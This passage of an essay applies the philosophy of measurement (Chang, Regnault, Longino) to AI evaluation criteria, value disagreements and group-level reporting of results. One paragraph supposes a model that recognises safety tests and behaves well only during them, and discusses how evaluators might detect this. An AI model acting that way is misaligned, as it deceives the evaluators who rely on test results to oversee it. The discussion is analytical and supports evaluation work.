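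This resembles Regnault's method, and it gives critics a specific claim to dispute. If the number of digits makes no difference, the hypothesis about digits was wrong. But the paper reports no experiments, and it says that nobody yet knows which features matter for most behaviours. Generalising from safe to dangerous cases also assumes that the same causes operate in both.

Another difficulty with the honesty example is that it records whether the system gives advice it is not supposed to give. A system could lie while refusing to give such advice, or give it with complete candour. Even a perfect curve of advice against pressure would not show whether "honesty" was the right name for the behaviour.

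### What prediction leaves open

Evidence can correct many criteria. A parent may want an assistant to refuse questions about drug doses because she thinks the answers cause overdoses. If a good study found that the answers prevent overdoses, she would have a reason to change her criterion without changing her values.

Another parent may object to such answers because he thinks they make drug use seem normal, which he considers bad in itself. The study doesn't address his reason. One test might predict overdoses, and another might predict how many people fail to get information they wanted. Follow-up data can show how accurate each test is, but not whether going without the information is a harm, or how many such cases are as bad as one overdose. A claim about which assistant does less harm is therefore a mixed claim, and the data bear on only part of it.

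*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* makes a similar distinction between temperature and quality of life. It finds that much of Chang's account applies to health questionnaires, but argues that people can standardise the meaning of "temperature" and can't standardise that of "quality of life". Physicists lost little by giving up the ordinary sense of "hot", but patients who hear that their quality of life has improved may reasonably ask whose idea of a good life the questionnaire used.

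People can also disagree about facts. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 requests for help with weapons in a safety test. If it were careless and complied 1% of the time, it would pass with a probability of about 0.00004, so the result is excellent evidence against carelessness. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would also pass. How reassuring the result is therefore depends on how likely someone thought this was beforehand, and two people can disagree about that without either misreading the result.

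Further experiments can help. An evaluator can vary the signs that a conversation is a test, as Regnault varied the glass, and see whether refusals fall. A determined sceptic can reply that the model still detected the test. The sceptic's theory stays open to evidence only if both sides agree beforehand on a result that would count against it.

### Criticism from many standpoints

The philosopher Helen Longino's account of objectivity doesn't require evidence to settle everything. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. The two readings of the safety test are an example. Because people who share an assumption may not notice it, Longino treats objectivity as a feature of communities, which are more objective the better they expose their assumptions to criticism. She asks for places where critics can publish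 objections, people who respond to them, some shared standards, and equal intellectual authority for qualified critics.

For an evaluator, this would mean responding to objections as well as inviting them. Suppose a team writes a test of good medical advice and rewards the answer "see your doctor". People who live six hours from the nearest doctor might object that the answer is often useless. The team would then have to change the test or explain why it shouldn't change. A criterion that has survived objections from rural patients, nurses and insurers is less likely to rest on one group's habits. It matters that these critics differ from one another, just as it mattered that Pouillet's instruments did.

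The main difficulty is who takes part. Criticism takes time, confidence and usually English, so the people a test affects most may be the least likely to comment on it. Somebody also has to decide who counts as qualified, and whether a company's lobbyist represents a standpoint or just an interest. So the choice of behaviours depends partly on a choice of people, which is open to the same objection. Longino also does not promise agreement, and the two parents may still disagree about drug questions after every objection and reply.

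### Separate results for separate groups

Evaluators can leave such a disagreement unresolved and report results by group. In a hypothetical survey, two groups of readers judge the same replies from assistants A and B. The figures are the share of replies that each group finds offensive.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5% | 12% | A |
| Second group | 15% | 6% | B |
| Average, both groups equal | 10% | 9% | B |
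| Average, first group 70% of users | 8% | 10.2% | A |
| Result for the less satisfied group | 15% | 12% | B |

Readers learn more from the first two rows than from any of the averages, and presenting those rows doesn't treat either group's standard as a mistake. Before concluding that the standards differ, however, the evaluator should check that both groups understood the question in the same way, because a clumsy translation of "offensive" could produce the whole difference in the table. Test designers similarly check for what *Validity* calls differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability.

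The evaluator also has to choose the groups. Dividing readers by age might show no disagreement, while dividing them by religion shows a great deal. Many people belong to several groups, and a group's average can hide a minority within it, as the overall average did. Finer divisions help, but the figures become less certain because each group has fewer readers.

Sometimes nobody needs to combine the results. A company can give each group the assistant it prefers, or let users change the settings. If one assistant did better in both groups, the choice would be easy. But a city that wants a single assistant for its public website has to pick A or B. It could count the groups equally, count every user equally, or protect the less satisfied group. There are serious arguments for each rule. In this survey, counting every user equally leads to A, while the other two rules lead to B.
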